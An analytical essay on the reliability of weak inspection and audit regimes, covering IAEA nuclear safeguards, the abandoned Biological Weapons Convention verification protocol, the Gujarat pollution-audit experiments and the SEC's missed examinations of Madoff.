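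US and IAEA officials told GAO that the new methods had revealed undeclared nuclear activities in Iran, South Korea and Egypt, but a former head of safeguards and other specialists cautioned that a determined country could still hide a weapons programme. From 2012 Russia and some other states challenged how the agency was applying its approach to whole countries, and some governments argued that it had no authority to look for undeclared material in countries without the protocol. Rockwood feared that if they prevailed, safeguards would revert to the methods that had failed in Iraq.

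### Strong and weak conclusions

The agency now issues two kinds of clean report. In the stronger one, known as the broader conclusion, it finds that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities. This means it has found no sign that declared material was diverted to weapons and no sign of undeclared material or activities. In the weaker one, it finds only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

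A country can receive the broader conclusion only if it has the Additional Protocol and the IAEA has finished evaluating the country as a whole. According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, and 137 of these also had the protocol. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137, including Morocco for the first time. For another 61, it could vouch only for declared material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol could receive at most the same assurance. By the middle of 2025, the IAEA counted 138 states with both.

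The weaker conclusion is close to what the agency had been able to report about Iraq before 1991. The two conclusions differ by a single word, "all" or "declared", so a hurried reader could easily confuse them. Careful readers still get a warning from the grading that they did not have in 1990, when the same limits were a general caveat about the whole system rather than a judgement on each country.

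The agency can also use the broader conclusion to economize. Once it is satisfied that a country has no secret reprocessing, it can cut inspections at an ordinary power reactor from four a year to one. In effect, it gives up some coverage of declared sites so that it can search more widely. After Iraq this seems sensible, but nobody has been able to test it properly. The 90% target applies to losses of declared material, and in both 1998 and 2005 GAO found no measure of success for detecting undeclared activities. A reader of the broader conclusion therefore knows that inspectors looked in more places, but not how likely they were to find any undeclared activity.

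In Iran the agency has been unable to do even the older kind of checking. Grossi told its general conference in September 2026 that inspectors had done no field verification there for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, according to *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. The agency had also lost track of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Grossi called this a serious proliferation concern, so governments have little excuse for treating the lack of new findings as a sign that nothing is wrong.

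## Biological weapons: the decision to have no inspection body

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, stockpile or transfer germs and toxins as weapons, but it has never had inspectors to check that they comply. By 2001 negotiators had drafted a supplementary treaty that would have created an inspectorate. The United States rejected it, and American officials argued that such weak inspection would create a false sense of security. The convention is therefore a real case of having no inspection body, which can be compared with cases of weak inspection, although nobody can know how the rejected inspectorate would have performed.

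### A ban without inspectors

Much of what a biological weapons programme needs also has uses in medicine and industry, so the convention bans only types and quantities of germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that judging whether a laboratory complies often means judging its intentions. A member that suspects another can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the article calls this a "political nonstarter".

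In 1986 and 1991 members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information about vaccine plants, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the commitment was not legally binding. Between 1987 and 1995 only 70 of the 139 members submitted any declarations, and 11 took part in every round. A panel of government experts concluded that declarations combined with on-site inspections could raise confidence and deter violations. Members set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which met from 1995. In April 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a 218-page compromise text.

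### The planned inspectorate

Tóth's draft would have required members to declare the biodefence and biotechnology facilities that they could most easily turn to making weapons. If a declaration raised doubts, other members could have asked for an explanation and possibly a visit. Small teams would also have visited declared facilities chosen at random to check that the declarations were accurate. Investigators could have gone at short notice to the scene of an alleged attack or to any site suspected of a violation, whether or not it had been declared. An earlier version of the draft, published by the United Nations, provided for a conference of members, an executive council and a technical secretariat to run the system.

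The inspectorate would have been small. Graham Pearson, a visiting professor at the University of Bradford who supported the protocol, wanted a "lean and mean" organisation less than half the size of the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. In *The Emerging Protocol* (1999), he estimated that it would have needed 208 staff, including 70 inspectors, and about $30 million a year to carry out roughly 100 visits and investigations.

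Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) calculated in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* that if members declared 2,500 facilities worldwide, random visits would reach 3.6% of them each year. No country would receive more than seven such visits a year, each by at most four people for at most two days.

At that rate, a declared facility would have about a 31% chance of at least one visit in ten years. Doubling the number of visits would raise the chance to about 53%, so more money would have made a real difference. But a visit would have detected a violation only if it was at a declared site and the visitors recognised it.

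### What visits could have found

Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group on 25 July 2001 that his government could not support the draft even with changes. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) records his argument that the draft would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance. He said the United States alone had thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and the list kept changing. Members would declare an almost random selection of them, inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection, and most visits would take place in the countries least likely to cheat. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". He also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

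Pearson and his co-authors replied that the selection was far from random, because the draft concentrated on the most relevant facilities. National surveys suggested that Canada would declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy about 40 and the five Nordic countries about 50 between them. They also pointed out that inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty, which Mahley had cited as an approach that worked, planned to visit only 0.1% of their largest class of declared plants in 2000.

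Mahley had the stronger argument about random visits. Seven visits a year among 5,000 relevant American facilities would cover 0.14% of them. Choosing the most relevant facilities would help catch a government that cheats carelessly, but a careful one would read the rules and do its weapons work somewhere else. Mahley's claim that no inspection could produce useful information is much harder to believe, since a visit can at least show that a declaration is false.

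He also said that regular visits to every declared facility would take a larger organisation, with more rarely skilled staff, than anyone in the Ad Hoc Group was willing to contemplate. The United States was partly responsible for this. Pearson and colleagues report that it wanted a small budget because it would pay a large share, and that it had successfully argued for fewer biodefence and production facilities to be declared. Mahley then complained that cheats could hide their work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". In February 2001 the United States had also proposed that field investigators be allowed to observe only areas outside buildings. This history is embarrassing for the American position, but it does not mean the visits would have been more likely to find a weapon.

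### Whether weak inspection would have raised the cost of cheating

Mahley saw nothing "remotely resembling a deterrent function" in the draft. Pearson and his co-authors answered that a government doing forbidden work at a declared site could never rule out being exposed by a visit or a request for clarification. Cheating would therefore be riskier for a government that joined the protocol. Other delegations defended the draft more cautiously, calling it flawed but a reasonable balance between intrusive inspection and the protection of secrets, according to Issues in Science and Technology. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part had just backed Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement.

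The reply is right about declared sites. If visitors always recognised a violation, a ten-year programme at one of those sites would run a 31% risk of exposure, which could deter a government that expected a heavy penalty. The obvious way to avoid that risk is to move the programme to an undeclared site. Iraq had to build a second nuclear industry to do this, but according to Mahley, almost any biological facility of reasonable size could be turned to weapons work. Moving a biological programme would probably have been cheap, so the random visits would have raised the cost of cheating by much less than nuclear inspections did.

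The investigations might have mattered more, because they could have reached undeclared sites. Pearson expected them to be extremely rare and highly political. Still, a government with intelligence about a secret laboratory could have taken it somewhere other than the Security Council.

Pearson and his co-authors complained mainly that the US government never compared the protocol with the convention alone. Without the protocol there would be no visits, no compulsory declarations and no organisation to investigate a suspicious facility. Even a low chance of detection is better than none, so Mahley's objections to the visits show only that the protocol would have been weak. To show that it would have been worse than having no protocol, he needed evidence that it would make people too trusting or weaken other defences.

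### The false sense of security

Mahley did not use the phrase "false sense of security" in his statement, but William Farish, the American ambassador in London, soon did. On 28 July he wrote to *The Independent* that under the protocol "People would labour under a false sense of security". In November John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a conference reviewing the convention that the protocol would give cheats a "stamp of approval" and a "safe harbor". He also complained that it would not have required them to declare their secret programmes. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, replied that the same could be said of the convention itself, which the United States fully supported.

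Of the four routes to harm, Farish had misreading in mind. It would have required people to trust protocol members more than they already trusted convention members, and the extra trust to exceed what the inspections justified. This is plausible for the public and for governments without good intelligence, since news that inspectors visit laboratories sounds reassuring to anyone who hasn't heard the 3.6% figure. It is much less plausible for the US government, whose own review had found 37 problems with the draft, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

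Pearson and his co-authors also thought that cheats would be unlikely to join the protocol. If so, joining would itself be useful evidence of compliance. If 10 of 100 countries have secret programmes and five of those 10 refuse to join, the risk that a member is cheating falls from 10% to 5.3% before any inspection. However, Iraq and North Korea both accepted nuclear inspections and cheated. Innocent countries may also stay out for other reasons, as the United States did.

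Mahley came closer to arguing that the new organisation would displace existing safeguards. He feared that it would compete with existing organisations, and he quoted another delegation's demand that separate export controls on biological materials "have to be dissolved" among the protocol's members. Losing those controls would have been serious, but Tóth's draft did not include the demand. Under the draft, members were to review their controls on such exports and strengthen them if necessary. Pearson and colleagues also expected governments to keep gathering intelligence. Countries that disliked export controls might have used the protocol to attack them later, so the risk was real, although nobody could say how large it was.

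Bolton's "safe harbor" meant protection that was more political than legal. A country accused of cheating could have pointed to an uneventful visit. This would have been a poor defence against a specific accusation, because supporters of random visits said the purpose was to build confidence in declarations, not to catch violators. Even without inspectors, an accused country can point to its membership of the convention.

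Mahley also objected that inspections could expose secrets. He argued that a factory's size and layout could reveal a company's costs and markets, and that a company that hid equipment to protect a trade secret might look guilty. He also feared for American biodefence research. His critics cited reports of 11 practice visits in countries from Brazil to Iran, which they said showed minimal risk to confidential information. They also quoted his September 2000 testimony that inspections of American chemical sites had not compromised secrets and that he was confident of achieving the same protection in biology. If the host has no weapons programme to hide, a practice visit provides good evidence about the protection of secrets but little evidence about whether inspectors would notice such a programme.

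### How a treaty without inspectors can mislead

The Soviet Union was a party to the convention and one of the three governments that kept its official documents. It ran a biological weapons programme from the 1920s until at least 1992, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It therefore violated the treaty for at least 17 years, during which no inspector ever reported that it was complying.

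The text of the convention shows how easily a country's silence can be taken for compliance. When governments negotiated it, the United States had already announced that it would destroy its biological weapons, and no other country admitted to having such weapons or factories to make them. Pearson and colleagues explain that this is why the article on destroying weapons does not mention production facilities. The negotiators wrote the article much as if there were no secret factories, although the Soviet programme was already decades old.

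If nobody inspects, the detection probability is zero, so the absence of reported violations should not reassure anyone. If, for example, 10% of countries have secret programmes and sign the convention as readily as the rest, a signatory is still 10% likely to be cheating. Someone who takes the signature as a sign of good faith and puts the risk at 3% underestimates it by seven percentage points, even though there is no inspection body to create false assurance.

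Estimating how many people the Soviet signature misled is harder. President Nixon ended the American programme unconditionally in 1969, before the convention existed, so trust in the treaty cannot explain that decision. Many Americans in the 1980 poll on arms talks did not trust Moscow's signature. The Soviet case does show that a treaty without inspectors can lend respectability to a country that is violating it, and it gives no reason to assume that people will expect violations when there is no inspectorate.

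Officials still appeal to the treaty in this way. On the day he rejected the protocol, Mahley told reporters that the ban remained the "solemn obligation" of all 143 members, according to USINFO (2001). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That may well be true, but a secret programme could have escaped notice in the years since, as the Soviet one did.

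A lack of inspectors can also make governments too suspicious of each other. Pearson and his co-authors observe that without declarations and visits, governments must rely on press reports and on intelligence that tends toward worst-case assumptions. They cite historical research which found that, before 1945, mistaken beliefs about other countries could lead governments to start their own biological weapons programmes. An inspectorate can therefore be useful by correcting false suspicions, even if it never finds a violation.

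### Twenty-five years without an inspectorate

The European Union, France and Germany wanted to keep negotiating after the American withdrawal, according to the Acronym Institute, but governments decided not to continue without the United States. In November 2001 Bolton accused Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, all members of the convention, of violating it. He also accused Syria, which had signed but not ratified it, and Sudan, which had done neither. When a journalist asked why the United States did not use the convention's consultation procedure, as Cuba had done in 1997, Bolton did not say whether it would. The United States offered nine voluntary measures instead of the protocol, including laws against possessing biological weapons and better monitoring of disease. On the last day of the conference it demanded an end to the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the meeting broke up without a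 final declaration.

About a dozen countries were then suspected of having active programmes. Nobody can say how many would have had them if the protocol had come into force, or how many have them now, because nobody carries out the inspections that might reveal them. Nobody could measure how likely inspectors were to detect a programme, or see whether governments relaxed once visits began. The case therefore does not show whether the protocol would have done more good than harm. The talks might have failed even without the American rejection, given the demands over export controls.

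The convention has a small support unit in Geneva, which is not an inspectorate. Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017) reported that the unit had three staff in 2017 and was at risk of closing because members had not paid their contributions. The convention's whole annual budget is just over $2.1 million, according to Mahasarakham University's *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention* (2022). The chemical weapons organisation still had about 500 staff in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*.

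| Organisation | Staff | Inspectors | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned biological inspectorate (Pearson's estimate) | 208 | 70 | About $30 million |
| Chemical weapons organisation in the late 1990s | 491 | 237 | About $60 million |
| Biological convention as it exists | 3 (in 2017) | None | Just over $2.1 million |

Rejecting a weak inspectorate did not lead to a stronger one. Pearson and his co-authors had warned in 2001 that another chance was unlikely for at least ten years. Members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they created a working group to consider it along with six other subjects. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. At the group's 2026 sessions, Iran and Russia objected to parts of the draft, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding"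 in the passages on verification.

The passages negotiated at the August session set out what future discussions of verification might cover. Members had provisionally agreed on almost all of them by the end of the session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would also create two new bodies, one to review developments in science and the other to promote international cooperation, but neither would be an inspectorate.

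The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and members will consider its report at a review conference in 2027. If members cannot agree on the whole text, all the provisional agreements lapse. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The group's chair wants the 2027 conference to be able to put some decisions into effect immediately, because the next one is not until 2032.

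## Pollution audits in Gujarat paid for below cost

Researchers could measure how often pollution auditors in the western Indian state of Gujarat missed violations, which nobody could do for the planned biological weapons inspectors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan sent independent teams to measure the same chimneys and drains again soon after the auditors had left. Factories hired the auditors and paid most of them much less than a full audit cost, so the auditors were both underfunded and dependent on the companies they checked.

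### How the audits worked

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's inspections were not controlling pollution and ordered plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit as well. The dirtiest plants had to use engineering colleges as auditors. The next group hired private firms, and the research is about these firms. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

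The rules looked strict. Each four-person team had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports and close a plant that filed no audit report.

The average fee was too low to cover a full audit under these rules. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480. A full audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees at the board's own rates for sampling and laboratory tests. A report for the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting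 firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), adds that the cheapest audit reports sold for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

The low price probably both caused bad audits and resulted from the auditors' dependence on the plants they audited. A plant that wants a favourable report has no reason to pay for measurements, and an auditor who invents readings can undercut one who takes them.

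### The experiment

The study covered all 473 plants that had to hire private auditors in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 the researchers randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the cost of an average full audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

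Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants that were audited under the old rules. The researchers did not tell the auditors to expect this and did not share the results with the board. They could therefore compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both sets of rules.

### What a clean report was worth

The clearest results are for particulates, the fine matter in smoke that damages lungs and hearts. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% over it. The auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the re-checks found only 19% in that range.

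Plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have turned on their filters for the day. Honest readings on those unusually clean days might explain some of the gap, but not why the readings bunched so tightly under the limit. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the re-checks found, which is what one would expect if many of them took no samples and wrote down a number just below the limit, rather than taking real samples and adjusting only the bad ones.

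Of every 100 plants, 59 were violating the limit, and the auditors reported 7 as over it. If all 7 really were over the limit, the detection probability was about 12%, and the other 52 violators were among the 93 plants with clean reports. A plant with a clean report therefore had a 56% chance of being in violation, compared with 59% for a plant with no report. If the auditors had picked the 7 plants at random, a clean report would have given no information about violations. A reader who took a clean report at face value would have thought the risk was zero, a false assurance of 56 percentage points.

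Particulates were an unusually bad case. The researchers also compared audits with re-checks across eight air and water pollutants. Their figures, put through the remaining-risk formula on the same assumption about false alarms, give these results:

| Readings | Really over the limit | Reported over the limit | Share of violations reported | Risk left after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
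| Particulates, old rules | 59% | 7% | 12% | 56% |
| All pollutants, old rules | 44.3% | 15.5% | 35% | 34% |
| All pollutants, new rules | 38.5% | 33.1% | 86% | 8% |

Even under the old rules, then, a clean reading for the average pollutant meant the risk of a violation was about ten percentage points lower. These percentages may not hold for every plant in the two regions, because the researchers gave priority to re-checking old-rule plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules.

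### What the new rules achieved

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Some false reporting continued: auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, although re-checks found 14% there.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few old-rule plants with extremely high readings, which the researchers had good reasons to think were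 genuine. When they capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but most were still over the limit. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit, and much less than an extreme polluter did.

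The economists estimated that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They called these figures far from definitive because they had left out some of the plants' costs and had to rely on outside estimates of the harm from pollution.

### How far the higher fee explains the change

The reform nearly doubled the auditors' average fee, but it also stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, added re-checks and later introduced bonuses for accuracy. All the plants under the new rules were subject to all of these changes, so the experiment cannot show how much the extra money contributed.

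Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. This largely rules out the explanation that the new rules attracted more honest or competent auditors. It also shows that a firm's overall wealth was not the obstacle to honest audits, because a firm with more money could have spent it on honest audits of all its clients. The fee for each audit could still have mattered, since the same firm was paid much more for some plants than for others.

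The auditors' costs suggest that the higher fee alone was not enough to make them report honestly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking readings instead of inventing them would have cost an auditor another 26,000 rupees per plant in travel and laboratory tests. The new fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. An average auditor would have made more money by accepting the higher fee and continuing to invent readings, so something else must have made honesty worthwhile, most likely the risk of a re-check.

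When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules, although the average fee stayed the same. This also suggests that how an auditor is paid can matter even when the total budget is fixed. However, the researchers did not randomise the bonuses, so something else could have changed at the same time.

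The economists believed each part of the package needed the others. Without re-checks, auditors could keep a higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant. Re-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still get business. And an auditor assigned at random cannot do a full audit if the fee does not cover the tests. The reasoning is convincing, but the sample was too small to test each part separately.

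The old system is therefore strong evidence that an audit can be nearly worthless when the audited company chooses the auditor and pays less than the work costs. It is much weaker evidence about an independent auditor who is short of money. Such an auditor might take half the samples and honestly report that the rest were missing, but nobody in Gujarat tried that.

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* suggests that similar reforms would probably work in other audit markets. The economists were more cautious about other industries and countries, though in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. AI companies that pay outside firms to audit them have created the same conflict of interest. An accountant may need more than a year to learn a client's books, so randomly reassigning auditors every year could cost more in finance than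 it did in Gujarat.

### Whether anyone believed the old reports

Before the experiment, the board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The board's review of the audits was mostly a formality. An industry association lost a court case to have the audits abolished, in which it complained that the board never followed up on them.

The board was not misled in the way the lender in the first section was, because it gave the audit reports almost no weight. That was about right for particulates but somewhat too sceptical for the average pollutant. The board still relied on its own inspections, and had inspected about 80% of the audited plants in the year before the study. The old audits mostly wasted money. Because the board could close any plant that filed nothing, plants paid about $480 a year for reports that hardly anyone used.

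Other people may have been more trusting. Residents near a plant could not have been misled by the contents of its audit if they never saw it, but knowing that a court had ordered audits may have reassured them. The researchers did not study this. They also had no group of plants without audits, so the experiment shows that good audits are better than bad ones, but not whether the bad ones were worse than none.

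Audits can do more damage where they replace inspections. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) cites research on pollution boards in northern India's Indo-Gangetic Plain. The research found that industries often hired their own auditors to show that they qualified for a permit, because the boards lacked the staff to check. If those audits were as bad as Gujarat's old ones, plants were getting permits based on almost no information.

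### More inspections by the government

During the same period, the economists ran another experiment with the board, on inspections by its own staff. It tests the effect of funding better than the audit experiment does, because the board carried out more inspections while keeping the same pollution limits, penalties and officials. The inspectors were also public employees whom the plants did not choose or pay.

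The board was short of staff and was inspecting highly polluting plants about half as often as its rules required. In an experiment described in the 2014 working paper *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose 481 of 960 polluting plants for extra inspections. The 960 included the 473 plants in the audit experiment. Scientists qualified to take samples were the scarcest staff, so the board rehired some who had recently retired and paired each with a serving engineer. Every morning the new teams received a random list of plants to visit.

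Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.2 per plant per year. The share of plants inspected less than once a year was 44% in the comparison group and 8% in the group with extra inspections. The board found about twice as many plants over the limit and more than doubled its formal citations for violations.

This activity had little effect on pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than four percentage points, from a base of 61%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about nine times in a hundred. Average pollution fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The board did not close significantly more plants or order more of them to install equipment.

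The extra inspections found hardly any more of the worst polluters. In the first year the board found 35 plants at more than five times the limit in the group with extra inspections and 33 in the comparison group. The board apparently already knew which plants these were, and its inspectors were visiting some of them up to nine times a year. Most of the additional violations were smaller ones that the board seldom punished severely. Plants also noticed less than half of the increase in inspections, which would have weakened any deterrence.

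In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the published version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues used a mathematical model of the board's behaviour to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing plants at random. They estimated that inspections the board targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation rather than a direct comparison of two groups of plants, so it depends on how well the model describes the board. The study also found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

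These results suggest that an understaffed inspection body can still reach many of the worst plants if its staff have some idea where to look and are free to go there. But targeting makes the lack of a recorded violation only slightly more reliable as a sign of compliance. In the earlier example of 1,000 factories, 200 of them breaking the rules, inspectors made 100 random visits and caught 12 violators. If 60 of those visits had been to violators, inspectors would have caught 36 at the same detection rate. Among the factories with no recorded violation, 17% would still have been breaking the rules, compared with 19% after random visits.

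The economists could estimate how many violations the auditors missed only because they chose plants to re-check at random, rather than only those that already looked suspicious. Random visits can also expose officials who deliberately avoid inspecting certain polluters. In Gujarat, such visits revealed no hidden group of extreme violators, which suggests that the board was not protecting such plants by leaving them uninspected.

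The two experiments overlapped, so some plants received both better audits and extra inspections. Each seemed to reduce pollution on its own, though the effect of the inspections was uncertain, but plants that received both showed little sign of either reduction. One explanation Duflo and colleagues offer is that the board learned nothing from honest audits that it had not already learned from inspections. If so, better audits are most useful where the government inspects least, and the reduction of 0.21 standard deviations, which comes only from plants without extra inspections, would overstate the benefit in a well-inspected industry.

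### What became of the reform

Since March 2015, the board's software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the whole state, so neither auditors nor officials can choose. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit. J-PAL presents this system as an expansion of the tested reforms, but doesn't mention routine re-checks or bonuses for accuracy when describing it. By the economists' own argument, leaving those out would seriously weaken the other reforms.

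The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG), which audits government programmes, later examined the new system in *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. It reviewed environmental audits of 26 industrial sites from 2017 to 2019. Some of the auditors' air readings did not match those of the board's inspectors or of automatic monitors at the plants. Only six of the 26 audits estimated the total quantity of pollution a plant emitted, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors or published the reports. CAG concluded that "the very purpose" of the audits was defeated.

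That verdict is harsher than the evidence supports. The state government replied that its limits apply to the concentration of pollutants, not the total quantity, so an audit without the total could still show whether a plant was complying. CAG looked at a small number of sites, many in heavy industries such as power, cement and refining, whereas the experiment had covered small and medium-sized plants, mostly in textiles. CAG also did not say whether the auditors' readings were usually too low. The mismatches are still worrying, because comparing audits with other measurements is how the board would discover that auditors had gone back to inventing readings.

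Meanwhile, the board had fewer people to make such comparisons. In February 2018 the state government abolished 223 of its 728 posts, and 105 of the remaining posts were vacant in 2021. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20 the number of industrial permits it had to oversee more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed rose by a quarter. CAG did not connect the cuts to the audits, though the pattern might suggest displacement, with better audits giving the government an excuse to cut inspectors.

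In 2025 the national government introduced environmental auditors across India, partly to "bridge the manpower and infrastructure deficits" of the pollution boards. At the state boards, 5,671 of 11,562 posts were vacant. According to Mongabay India, either a board or the industry can hire the new auditors. The rules forbid auditors to have other financial ties to the companies they audit, but do not address the conflict of interest when a company pays for its own audit. Fees will be set by later government guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reads the possible random assignment of auditors as a reference to the Gujarat experiment, and argues that the scheme also needs pooled payment and strong penalties for false reports.

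Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of the pollution board in the state of Bihar, told Mongabay India that boards still have to act on the violations auditors report. Boards often depend on other authorities to close a plant or collect compensation, which can mean long delays or no enforcement.

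## The SEC's examinations of Bernard Madoff

Between 1992 and 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices US financial markets, carried out three examinations and two investigations relating to the financier Bernard Madoff. Each time it failed to notice that he was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones. An official inquiry later found that the examinations had helped him attract clients.

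Madoff ran two businesses. One was a well-known market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares so that others can trade. In the other, he managed money for individuals, charities and funds. He claimed steady profits from a common strategy that combined shares with options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price), but he was not making the trades. He confessed in December 2008, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison. Senators put the amount stolen at $50 billion or more, a figure that probably included profits that existed only on his clients' statements.

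Within a week of the confession, the SEC's chairman asked its inspector general, David Kotz, to find out what had gone wrong. Kotz's staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. Kotz (2009) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that he had found no improper connection to Madoff that influenced the SEC's staff, and no interference by senior officials. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who depended on the plants they checked, the SEC's examiners were independent and had legal power to demand records, but they still missed the fraud.

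### Six complaints and five inquiries

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. The earliest concerned Avellino & Bienes, an unregistered investment company that offered "100%" safe investments and placed all its clients' money with him. Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, sent versions of another complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. His 2005 version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". In 2003 a hedge fund manager wrote that nobody could reproduce Madoff's returns and questioned whether Madoff was trading as many options as he claimed.

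In April 2004 SEC examiners found internal emails in which another firm's employees discussed their investment with Madoff. In one email, an employee worked out step by step why Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trades. Kotz counted these emails as a complaint. In October 2005 an anonymous informant told the SEC that he had withdrawn more than $5 million and suspected a scheme "on a massive scale". A "concerned citizen" wrote in December 2006 and again in March 2008, adding the second time that Madoff kept two sets of records.

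Four of the six complaints led to inquiries:

| Inquiry | What prompted it | What staff concentrated on | Independent check left unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Suspicions about Avellino & Bienes | Madoff's own records | Staff got share-depository records from Madoff, not from the depository |
| 1992 investigation | The same suspicions | Avellino & Bienes | Staff took no steps to investigate Madoff |
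| 2004 examination, Washington | The hedge fund manager's complaint | Front-running | Staff drafted a request for trading data but never sent it |
| 2005 examination, New York | The emails found in 2004 | Front-running | A financial institution reported no trades, and nobody followed up |
| 2006–07 investigation, New York | Markopolos's 2005 complaint | Whether Madoff should register as an adviser, and what his funds told investors | Staff learned that he held no options on a certain date, and went no further |

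Front-running means trading ahead of a client's large order to profit from the price change it will cause. It would have been a much smaller crime than a Ponzi scheme, and Markopolos had mentioned it as an unlikely alternative. The SEC's Boston office took his complaint seriously and passed it to New York, where investigators discounted it partly because he was not an insider and might be after a reward. Kotz pointed out that a reward was possible only for front-running, the explanation Markopolos thought less likely.

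The staff caught Madoff in contradictions and then accepted his explanations. He told investigators that standing on the trading floor gave him a feel for when the market would move. The Washington and New York examiners did not know about each other's work until Madoff told one team that he had already given the information to the other. *Mets Owner Among Hedge Fund Fraud Victims*, an ABC News article, quotes an SEC statement that the 2005 examination found three violations of "best execution" rules, which concern the prices that brokers obtain for clients. One examiner complained to Kotz's office that a typical colleague would notice trivial problems and miss glaring ones.

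### The check that nobody completed

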